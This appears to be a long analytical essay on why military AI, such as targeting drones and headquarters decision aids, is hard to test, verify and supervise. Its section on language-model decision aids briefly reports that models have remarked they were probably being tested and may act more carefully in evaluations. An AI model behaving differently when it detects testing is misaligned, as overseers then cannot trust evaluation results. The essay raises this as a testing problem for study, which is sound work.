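Engineers faced this problem decades ago in systems with much stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, applies the same formula to flight computers whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A computer that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 computers running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

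Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they found it and projecting the improvement. They used records from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is then *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds on the next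 thousand. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers built the program.

Their data from a command-and-control system show that testing has diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up early, leaving those that testers seldom see. By the 40th failure, testers had run the software for 22 times as long as its estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times as long.

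Despite these results, it may still be possible to test a weapon adequately. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that adds risk also protects its users from the enemy. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), objecting to readers who credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Writing from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in some useful cases, but probably not in all of them.

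One failure in 1,000 flights is a modest requirement by aviation standards. The hypothetical drone's testers would struggle mainly because each version lasts only four weeks and the army wants to fly it in many places.

### When the field differs from the range

The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. Twenty flights in one week, over the same range, in the same weather and against the same dummies, may all succeed for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all the flights in a week succeed or fail together, 80 flights over four weeks amount to four trials and support only the claim that the failure rate is below 53%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers statistical methods for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent, but these methods cannot make up for a lack of variety in the tests.

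A more serious problem is that test flights may not resemble flights in war. Recent work on radar images suggests how much this can matter. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path, even at night and through cloud. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that neural networks now identify vehicles with about 99% accuracy under the standard conditions of MSTAR, a long-used set of such images. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set, accuracy is very low when networks are trained on simple scenes and tested on cluttered ones.

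To find out why, the researchers removed the vehicles from the ATRNet-STAR images. The software still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, whereas guessing among the 40 types would score only a few per cent. It had learned to associate vehicles with the ground around them. When the researchers removed the background instead, accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes rose by 8 percentage points. Testers who used images from the same sites as the developers would have seen an excellent score and had no reason to suspect a problem.

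The researchers also varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. Accuracy depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the training covered. An army therefore gains little from more images like those it already has. It needs to identify the gaps between its training angles and collect images that fill them.

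*ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper on the larger image set, reports no good method for handling changes of scene and angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, says that changes of sensor and of the target's own configuration also degrade performance. These results come from public research, and the ATRNet-STAR set contains civilian vehicles, so they do not give the error rate of any fielded weapon. They do show that a system can score 99% without having learned what a vehicle looks like.

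Better software does not reliably remove the difficulty. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that find landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The programs ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and larger models did not consistently solve the problem. The program that performs best in a trial on one range may therefore be the wrong one for an army to buy for use in another country.

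Suitable test images can also be hard to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled pictures of 15 types of military vehicle from public sources, but could find camouflaged examples of only seven. For multispectral camouflage, which works against several kinds of sensor, it had 69 images of four types. Even a perfect score on 69 images would only support the claim that the error rate is below 4.2%. Most of the camouflage pictures were close-ups from ground level, unlike a drone's distant view from above.

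Testing can even make a weapon less reliable outside the test setting. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen when developers repeatedly adjust a weapon until it does well in one setting. Their example is a system trained on images from many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe. The adjustments can improve its performance in Europe but worsen it in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images.

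### Enemies, updates and swarms

An enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for a drone's weaknesses. Suppose the hypothetical drone mistakes one particular arrangement of farm machinery for an air-defence vehicle, and encounters that arrangement once in 2,000 flights. On average, the drone meets the army's requirement. But an enemy who discovers the mistake can put the same arrangement in every field, and the drone will fail on nearly every flight, even though its software hasn't changed. The failure rate measured on the test range no longer applies, because it depended on how often the arrangement occurred by chance.

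*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed to defeat recognition software cut one program's score from 99.5% to 38.2% on edited images. Real fabric and paint in real light may work less well. But defenders are already trying, as with the plastic sheets around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, and they can put up a sheet in an afternoon. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but a clean result shows only that those people found no weakness in the time they had.

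Software that keeps learning after an army fields it poses another problem for testing. Developers train and freeze most current systems, then later replace them with another frozen version. A commentary carried by Homeland Security News Wire discusses weapons that would instead keep adjusting to battlefield data. Certification shows that a weapon met certain requirements at a certain time, so it means less as the weapon changes. The enemy also controls part of what such a weapon's sensors detect and could use decoys to distort what it learns. The commentary acknowledges that the drones near Chasiv Yar and in Zaporizhzhia did not keep learning in this way.

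Continual learning leaves testers even less time than a four-week update does. If every drone adjusts its software after every flight, testers get only one trial of each version. An army can avoid this by collecting data from all its drones, retraining the software centrally and testing the result before release, but this delays the updates that continual learning was meant to speed up.

Swarms take even more testing. If ten drones fly separately and each fails once in 1,000 flights, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%. If they share sensor data, one drone that mistakes a tractor for a target can send the other nine to attack it. Testers cannot measure that risk by flying the drones one at a time. They have to count each flight of the whole swarm as one trial, so 2,995 trials of a ten-drone swarm take 29,950 individual flights. A swarm that has lost three drones or half its radio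 links may also behave differently from an intact one, so testers must cover each of those conditions too.

### Language models in decision aids

The invented decision aid should be easier to test than the drone in one respect, because its testers can replay a month of recorded images and radio traffic in an hour. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers can demonstrate very high reliability in a feasible period if a system receives inputs only rarely and can be run much faster than real time. But they pointed out that someone has to determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. To check a ranked list of suspected artillery positions, the testers need to know where the enemy's guns actually were when the data was recorded.

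General-purpose language models make that marking much harder. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir says users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask questions in plain English. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two military models that developers had demonstrated by 2024: Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and the Chinese army's ChatBIT. They describe Defense Llama as a tool for command, targeting and combining reports.

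Recognition software assigns an image a label from a fixed list. An officer can ask a language model anything, such as which of the suspected guns could have moved since noon, or why the third position ranks above the fourth. Testers would have to sample from the questions that officers will ask in a future war. The model may also answer differently if the officer rewords a question, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

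Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. For example, every sentence in a summary can be true even though it omits that the only sighting was nine hours old. One analyst might call that omission a failure, while another might consider it a reasonable way to keep the summary short. Until the testers agree, they cannot count failures or calculate 3/*p*.

The model also changes. Its supplier may replace it for commercial reasons, regardless of the army's test schedule, and staff may change its instructions or the documents it uses. When an army switches suppliers, most of its evidence about the old model's answers no longer applies. The White House order to phase out Anthropic's tools, which a judge temporarily blocked, would have forced federal agencies to make such a switch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that models which advise commanders may drift in ways their operators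 cannot detect.

Tests also become less informative over time. Suppose the testers write 500 questions with agreed answers, and a new model gets all of them right. That supports an error rate below 0.6% on questions of that kind. But by then the staff have probably noticed that the new model is better and started giving it harder work, for which the old questions are a poor test. If the questions have leaked into the model's training data, the score may only show that it memorized the answers. Writing replacements takes specialists who understand both artillery and the classified sources, and a headquarters at war will want those people for other work.

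A model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers have seen language models output statements, partway through a safety test, that they were probably being tested. Exercises tend to be tidier than real staff work, with invented place names and all the relevant facts on one page. If a model responds more carefully when it detects these signs, even a long record without failures shows only how it behaves in exercises. Testers could hide test items in real work, but in a brigade headquarters that would mean showing an invented enemy position to an officer who has the authority to shell it and could order fire on a real place.

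### What evidence can carry over

All these calculations treat each version of a system as entirely new. Some engineers object to this, with good reason. If last month's drone made 3,000 faultless flights and this month's differs only in how it compresses video, it would be strange to ignore those flights when testing the new one.

Existing standards are often strict about counting past use as evidence of safety. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that a widely used industrial safety standard accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think an engineer could reasonably call that draconian, since small changes rarely reduce reliability by much. They propose stating how confident one is that the new system or setting is no worse than the old one, then using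 that to calculate how much evidence the old record provides.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will do no worse in summer. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season.

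With 200 faultless summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. A thousand faultless winter scenarios raise it to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high confidence can go. Most of the final confidence existed before the car had driven anywhere, so the result depends heavily on whether the initial 80% was justified.

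Salako and colleagues show that old evidence can be worth much more than that, or nothing. In one of their examples, a car with a long safe record in one city may need few or no further miles in a second city before its makers can claim it is as safe as a human driver, provided they have strong grounds for believing the second city is no harder to drive in. If those grounds are weaker than their confidence in the car's basic design, the record from the first city does not reduce the required miles at all.

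A longer record in the first city can eventually increase the number of new miles required in the second. The calculation has to allow for the worst case that fits the evidence, and millions of faultless miles in the first city don't rule out a car that drives very well there and badly in the second.

For the invented drone, an argument of this kind needs several assumptions:

- the new version, terrain or enemy causes no more failures than the old one, and the testers can give a reason for their degree of confidence in this, such as how often past updates made things worse;
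- the old flights included the situations that matter now, in known proportions;
- the record of those flights is accurate, including what the drone attacked and what it wrongly ignored;
- the testers settled their starting beliefs before they saw which ones gave the most convenient answer.

The first assumption is hard to support for software that learns from data. A programmer can often trace what a one-line change to ordinary code affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any image. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore states that using data from earlier versions to support reliability claims about machine-learned components is probably infeasible. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and their example keeps the car's software fixed.

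A good record with similar products helps even less. Littlewood and Strigini considered a manufacturer whose method has produced *n* systems, all of them good. For an observer with no other information, the probability that the next will also be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of being bad. The calculation assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

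Deliberately hard tests are a better approach. Salako and colleagues describe test conditions that contain the same types of situation as real use, but more of the difficult ones. If the system does well in these tests, it should do at least as well in the field. For the drone, this would mean more decoys, more tractors and worse light than the crews expect to meet. The approach depends on the testers knowing which situations are difficult for the drone, and the networks that recognised vehicles by their backgrounds show that testers may not know this.

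### Whether combat can replace testing

Combat gives armies evidence that no test range can match. Suppose the army launches 2,000 of the hypothetical drones every four weeks. If it could establish that none of them had attacked the wrong thing, it could claim a failure rate below 0.15% before the next update. Combat also exposes the drones to the enemy's latest decoys and jammers, which testers would otherwise have to imagine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite performance gaps between exercises and combat as a risk of military AI, so some problems will appear only in combat.

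However, the army rarely has 2,000 known outcomes, because a drone without a radio link sends back no pictures and then destroys itself. If crews could confirm what 200 of the drones hit and found no failures, that would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The 200 would also be a biased sample, because crews can more easily inspect a strike near their own lines than one behind an enemy-held village, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians.

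*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a driverless car should brake. A log that records only that the software failed, and not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake, can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Some failures are also hard to recognise. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Investigators of a drone strike would have to do the same from the damage, and they would have no strike site to examine when a drone flew past a real target.

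A fall in reported errors is not enough to show that a system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses a similar trend in driverless cars, where human drivers have to take over less and less often. It describes projections of that trend as useful for planning but argues against basing safety decisions directly on them. In a war, reported errors can fall because the software has improved, but also because the front has moved away from villages or because crews have stopped reporting errors.

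Learning from combat also endangers people near the target. After 80 test flights without a failure, testers have ruled out failure rates of 3.7% and above. At a rate just below that, 2,000 launches in the first four weeks would produce more than 70 wrong attacks. Combat evidence arrives only after first use, so it can end a control lag but not prevent one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments that need real combat to test their systems may seek it out.

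Combat feedback works better as a supplement to testing, with the system released in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on driverless cars, in which operators start with limited use and expand it as the safe record grows. An army could first use the hypothetical drone against air-defence sites in empty desert, with a second drone filming every strike, and allow it near villages only after several hundred confirmed results. The army would have to leave the software unchanged during each stage, even though the enemy could change its decoys.

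## What proof, simulation and automatic limits can secure

If an army must leave its drone's software unchanged while crews confirm several hundred strikes, it has good reason to look for evidence other than flight counts. A mathematical proof can cover more cases than anyone could fly, and a simulator can run thousands of flights overnight. An automatic limit can keep a drone inside its area even if nobody knows how often its other software goes wrong.

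### Proving that a classifier keeps its answer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Engineers have done this for ordinary software, but verifying neural networks remains an open problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

A standard property for software that labels images is robustness. Take a photograph *x*₀ that the hypothetical drone's software labels "air-defence vehicle", and let the brightness of each pixel rise or fall by up to ε. The software is robust around that photograph if the label never changes:

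for every image *x* with |*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ ε at each pixel *i*, score("air-defence vehicle") > score(any other label)

Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. If ε is two steps, each brightness value can take five levels, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The number of possible images has more than 2,100 digits, so testers could never try them all.

A solver takes the network, the range of images, the property and a time limit. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an image in the range that gets the wrong label) or no answer. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each neuron could produce. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and passes on a positive input unchanged.

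A toy network with two neurons shows why this becomes computationally demanding. Suppose only one pixel may change, by up to one unit. Neuron A outputs the size of any increase in the pixel's brightness, and neuron B outputs the size of any decrease. Each outputs zero otherwise. "Air-defence vehicle" beats "tractor" by a margin of 1.5 − A − B. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the solver's first estimate of the worst margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which would mean a wrong label.

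But a pixel cannot get brighter and darker at once, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the pixel gets brighter, B is zero, and if it gets darker, A is zero. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases. Since these cover every possibility, the solver has proved the property.

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons could produce more than a billion cases. The best solvers use graphics processors to calculate tighter ranges first, then split only where those ranges are not enough to determine the answer. Larger networks still tend to take longer to check because they have more neurons that may need splitting.

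### What solvers managed in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Results varied widely between sets of problems. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
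| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Recognise indoor objects while the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
| Classify small images, with a short time limit for the solver | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

Solvers have improved on the aircraft problems. When researchers first published the problems, solvers took between a few seconds and several days on each, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the winner solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each.

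A problem counts as solved whether the solver proves the network robust or finds a counterexample. In the third row, the winner solved 152 problems, proving robustness in 25 and finding a counterexample in 127. A high solve rate therefore shows that the solver is good, but the network may still be poor.

The rates also depend on which problems the organisers chose. One set, which is not in the table, comes from six networks that a researcher at RWTH Aachen University trained to be provably robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it finished 95% of them. He then picked 60 for the competition, giving extra weight to hard ones, and the solver finished 63% of those.

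Even these networks were far from reliable. One labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but was both correct and provably stable on only 66% when each pixel could change by two steps. A similar network labelled 57% correctly, and was both correct and provably stable on 35% when each pixel could change by eight steps. If the drone attacked only when it had such a proof, it would ignore many real targets.

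The competition's networks are also often simpler than the ones engineers use. The largest has 138 million parameters, but the competition's version of YOLO, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, has a much smaller core than the original and accepts images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

Solvers can be wrong too. In Ladner and colleagues' count, the winner had one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample, the fourth-place solver had 94, and a new solver with a last-minute bug had 955. The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand, and they catch a false proof only when another solver finds a valid counterexample. They want each solver eventually to write out its proof so a separate program can check it. Computers also round numbers in slightly different ways, so an image very close to the boundary between two labels may get one label on the solver's computer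 and another on the drone's.

### Why a proof about pixels says little about the target

Image-recognition software is robust if it gives a slightly changed image the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. If the software mislabels a tractor as an air-defence vehicle, a solver may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake for every small change in brightness.

The proof also covers only images very close to those the testers already have. The indoor-object problems in the table allow the camera to move by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers in less than a millionth of a second. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks labels 96% of German signs correctly but only 82% of Chinese signs of the same types, a drop that proofs about German photographs would not have revealed.

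Engineers could in principle extend proofs to larger movements and other countries. They cannot use such proofs to establish whether a target is military, because a truck carrying shells and a truck carrying flour can produce the same pixels, so nobody can define the difference as a property of the image.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that there is no method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance that is comparable to the measurements used in nuclear inspections. For example, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz think this work is not yet conclusive enough for experts to accept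 generally.

Proofs are more useful when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers that describe the encounter between two aircraft, so engineers can state which advice would be wrong across a region of possible encounters. The winner also solved all 12 problems in another set, which required proof that a control system described by two to six numbers stays safe from any permitted starting point. Similar methods might prove that the hypothetical drone's steering software never makes it turn too tightly, but they would not show that the drone is heading towards the right vehicle.

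### What simulated flights can show

*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says that formal methods are hard to apply to AI, so developers judge its reliability mainly through simulation and operational tests, which give only a partial picture.

To simulate the hypothetical drone, engineers need mathematical models of its flight, its camera and the ground below. They also choose a range for everything that can vary, such as cloud, time of day and the number of decoys. The computer picks a value from each range, draws what the camera would see and gives the picture to the drone's real software. It then moves the simulated drone as the software commands and draws the next picture. At the end of the flight, the testers get a record of what the drone attacked and what it ignored.

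The indoor-object problems take their pictures from dense three-dimensional maps of realistic indoor scenes, which let a computer work out the view from different camera positions. Researchers at Stony Brook University generate theirs with a neural network that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance.

Joining such a generator to the software under test makes more proofs possible. In one set of competition problems, a generator draws what an aircraft's camera sees on a taxiway, and a controller uses the picture to steer. The solver has to consider only four numbers (the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two that vary the surroundings) instead of every pixel. The winner solved all 60 problems. The results hold only for pictures the generator can draw, so they do not cover glare on a wet taxiway if it never learned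 to draw that.

Engineers check a simulator by carrying out the same manoeuvre in the model and in reality and comparing the measurements. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example from flight tests in September 2024. It describes Guardrails, safety software for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. The software uses a simple model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. In the model, the load on the aircraft approaches the commanded value smoothly and never overshoots, so the engineers limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity. In flight, the load went outside these limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response is more complicated.

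Engineers can allow for that kind of gap with a margin. If the worst overshoot were 0.3 g, they could cap the command at 3.7 g. But if the simulator contains no plywood decoys like those the enemy is building, testers have no measurement to base a margin on.

Extra simulated flights do not help with situations that the simulator leaves out. Suppose testers show that the drone fails in fewer than 0.1% of simulated flights, but 2% of real flights involve something the simulator leaves out, a share the testers would not know in practice. In the worst case the drone fails in all of those flights, so the tests show only that the real failure rate is below about 2.1%. Ten times as many simulated flights could lower the limit for simulated flights to 0.01%, but the limit for real flights would fall only to about 2.0%.

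*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute fortiss, proposes adapting civilian simulation for military use. It argues that engineers have shown that many of the necessary methods work in cars, factories and energy systems, but have not yet validated them against an enemy. The proposed plan starts with adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027 and ends with validation under realistic operational conditions in 2029 and 2030. Sofia and colleagues expect military software to change within days or hours, so the drones that Russia and Ukraine were flying in 2026 will have gone through many versions by then.

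### How an F-16 avoids the ground

In run-time assurance, engineers add a simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complex system when it is about to break a stated limit, so nobody has to prove that the complex system itself will behave well. Engineers need a way to measure how close the system is to the limit, a rule for when to step in, and a backup controller that can reliably bring the vehicle back to safety.

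The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has a monitor that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If the monitor predicts a collision, a backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in the F-16, partly because hard turns can make pilots disorientated or unconscious. Engineers published an account of the system's design and flight tests in 2011, and NASA reported tests of a version for small uncrewed aircraft in 2015. The system's response does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it could protect an aircraft flown by AI as well as one whose pilot is unconscious.

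The switching rule must not intervene too early. A pilot deliberately flying low through a valley may turn off a system that keeps pulling the aircraft up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) aims to avoid such interruptions.

Guardrails replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Several times a second or faster, such a filter has to work out what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. It finds *h*, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the turn. The backup controller's share of control is then

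λ = *e*^(−β*h*)

and the pilot has the remaining 1 − λ. The engineers choose β, which sets how late and how sharply the software steps in. If β is 1, the backup controller has 5% of the control when *h* is 3, 37% when *h* is 1, and all of it when *h* reaches zero. At that point the turn is still just possible, so within the model the aircraft can never cross the limit.

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base tried to break these limits. In one test they flew the aircraft towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then towards a floor of 18,700 feet. In another they spent ten minutes repeatedly turning towards a geofence, an invisible boundary, while the software also enforced an altitude floor and limits on g. Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft completed all 14 planned tests and stayed within every limit except for the small overshoots in g.

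The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the software stepped in earlier than necessary near the floor. Like any monitor, Guardrails protects only against the dangers its designers have specified. They had set no limit on the aircraft's pitch or on the angle of its wings to the airflow, so in some tests it lost speed rapidly.

The VISTA can fly under an AI pilot, but human pilots flew it in these tests. The tests are still useful evidence because Guardrails treats commands the same way whatever their source, and the pilots were trying to defeat it. However, an AI pilot might combine commands in ways that no test pilot tried. The lead author also runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety software, so independent replication would be valuable.

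Fourteen successes alone would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 19%. Most of the confidence in Guardrails has to come from the mathematics of the backup turn, while the flights check that the model is close enough to the aircraft. Combining a proof with a few well-chosen tests can save thousands of flights if engineers can write the limit as a number.

### Limits on area, time and type of target

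Run-time assurance is a natural way to enforce the Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon must keep to its intended area and period. For the hypothetical drone, the area is a box five kilometres wide and the period is forty minutes.

To stay in the box, the drone must start turning before it reaches the edge. At speed *V* and bank angle φ, the radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 metres a second and 45 degrees, the radius is 163 metres. If the drone's estimate of its position can be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor has to act 263 metres from the edge, ignoring wind and the time it takes to roll into the turn. The drone can search freely in only 80% of the box. If jamming raises the position error to 500 metres, that share falls to 54%.

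The army can accept that loss, but it needs to know how large the error could be. An enemy who sends false satellite signals could make the monitor place the drone inside the box when it is already over the next village. A second source of position, such as recognising crossroads from the air, would make this deception harder.

A time limit is easier to enforce because a clock is cheap and hard for an enemy to interfere with. The time limit also restricts how much can change after the crew approve the attack, although a bus can arrive beside a target well within forty minutes. It is difficult to decide what the drone should do when its time runs out. An F-16 can climb and keep flying, but a small drone with a nearly empty battery has to land. It needs a reliable way to disarm its warhead and should preferably come down in a field.

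Limits on the type of target are much harder to monitor. If the monitor uses the same recognition software as the drone, both will mistake the same tractor for an air-defence vehicle. A separate sensor would help. Some air-defence vehicles carry a radar, and the monitor could use a receiver on the drone to check for its signal before allowing an attack. The limit would then be "attack only vehicles that are emitting this signal", which an instrument can check. The enemy could still place a cheap transmitter on a tractor or switch the real radar off.

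No instrument measures whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight may wear the same uniform and stand in the same place as one who is about to shoot. A civilian may carry a tool that looks like a rifle from above. The drone's fallback is to call off the attack, which it can do until the final moments of its dive, but the monitor cannot determine when to trigger it. Calling off the attack whenever there is doubt would be safe for people on the ground, but there is almost always some doubt about a person's status, so the drone would rarely attack people at all.

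Automatic limits can also help with decision aids. Every sighting that the hypothetical headquarters software uses has a time attached, so a monitor could hold back any suspected artillery position whose latest sighting is more than an hour old. It could also hold back positions within 500 metres of a listed hospital. As a fallback, it would send each position it holds back to an officer, with the reason. The monitor would catch the nine-hour-old sighting that a language model left out of its summary, but not a field hospital that opened yesterday and is missing from the list.

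### What defence research programmes have produced

The Guardrails flights are one of the clearer results of defence research on assurance. A test and evaluation programme of the US Air Force's research office supported the work. The project's engineers believe the flights were the first use of this type of controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The paper appeared about eighteen months later. Researchers have also applied run-time assurance to spacecraft, and *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) cites studies of satellite docking by controllers that learn by trial and error.

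Defence money has also helped build the field of neural-network verification. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge support from the US Air Force and from Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, though two companies paid for the competition's computing. The field is growing. Eleven teams submitted solvers in 2026, up from eight entrants in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition publishes its problems, results and testing platform, so military laboratories in any country can use them.

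These products are useful, but they concern the flight of an aircraft or the stability of a label. None gives an army a validated way to check whether software has chosen the right target. Fujimoto and Benz believe that research into such risks critically lags behind military adoption, and Human Rights Watch says that adoption is outpacing testing. Both argue for policy changes without measuring the lag. The evidence points to a short lag or none for altitude limits, but the lag for target selection can't yet be calculated because there is no date to calculate it from.

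### Whether AI speeds up checking as much as building

AI that writes software could help control research catch up. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, to build a solver called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, against 3,164 for the winner and 2,679 for the solver in third place. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. Nnenum, which Bak first published in 2021 and which he and Wehbe also entered, came eleventh with 1,378.

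This is only one project, and its circumstances were favourable. Bak is an expert who helps to organise the competition, so he knew what a good solver should do. Most of the techniques in Vibecheck came from earlier research, although its developers think one part may be new. The competition also provided thousands of problems on which the programming tool could check its work. The clean record means only that nobody found Vibecheck making an error, which is weaker than a proof that its code is correct.

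A proof can be very hard to find, but a small program can check each of its steps. This advantage should grow as AI improves, because an army could accept a proof from an AI system it did not trust, as long as it trusted the checker. If solvers start to produce such proofs routinely, as the competition's organisers hope, AI could do much of the work of verifying each new version of a drone's steering software. People would still have to make sure they had asked it to prove the property they needed.

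Weapons developers can use the same programming tools, and may gain more from them than testers do. Suppose the drone's developers need four weeks for an update, three for programming and retraining and one for trying it out. The testers need twenty weeks, six for writing tests and analysing results and fourteen for flying. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster on both sides, an update takes 1.3 weeks and a full test takes 14.6. Developers become about three times as fast, but testers only about 1.4 times as fast. The developers would then finish about eleven updates during each full test, up from five.

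The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much of the checking has to happen outdoors. Checking a rule that holds back old sightings in a decision aid is nearly all desk work, and AI could speed it up as much as it speeds up work on the aid. To check how a drone selects targets, testers need aircraft, ranges and copies of the enemy's latest decoys, and someone has to inspect what the drone hit.

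## How well people supervise automated systems

Soldiers often receive a system before testing is complete, and no automatic limit can block every bad target. Armies therefore rely on human supervisors to catch what the engineers and testers missed. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision for more than forty years, mostly in industrial plants and cockpits. Experiments with soldiers and targeting software are much newer.

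### Early research on supervision

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well. She also noted that even a motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on full automation for navigation decisions took longer to decide for themselves after it failed than people who had worked without it. Psychologists call such people "out of the loop" because they have lost track of the situation. An officer who must approve every attack is formally in the loop but can still lose track of the situation in this way.

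In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people with more automation tended to do worse, particularly if the software selected actions as well as analysing information. The hypothetical decision aid begins to select actions when it ranks objects in images as targets instead of only labelling them.

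### Following a machine that guesses
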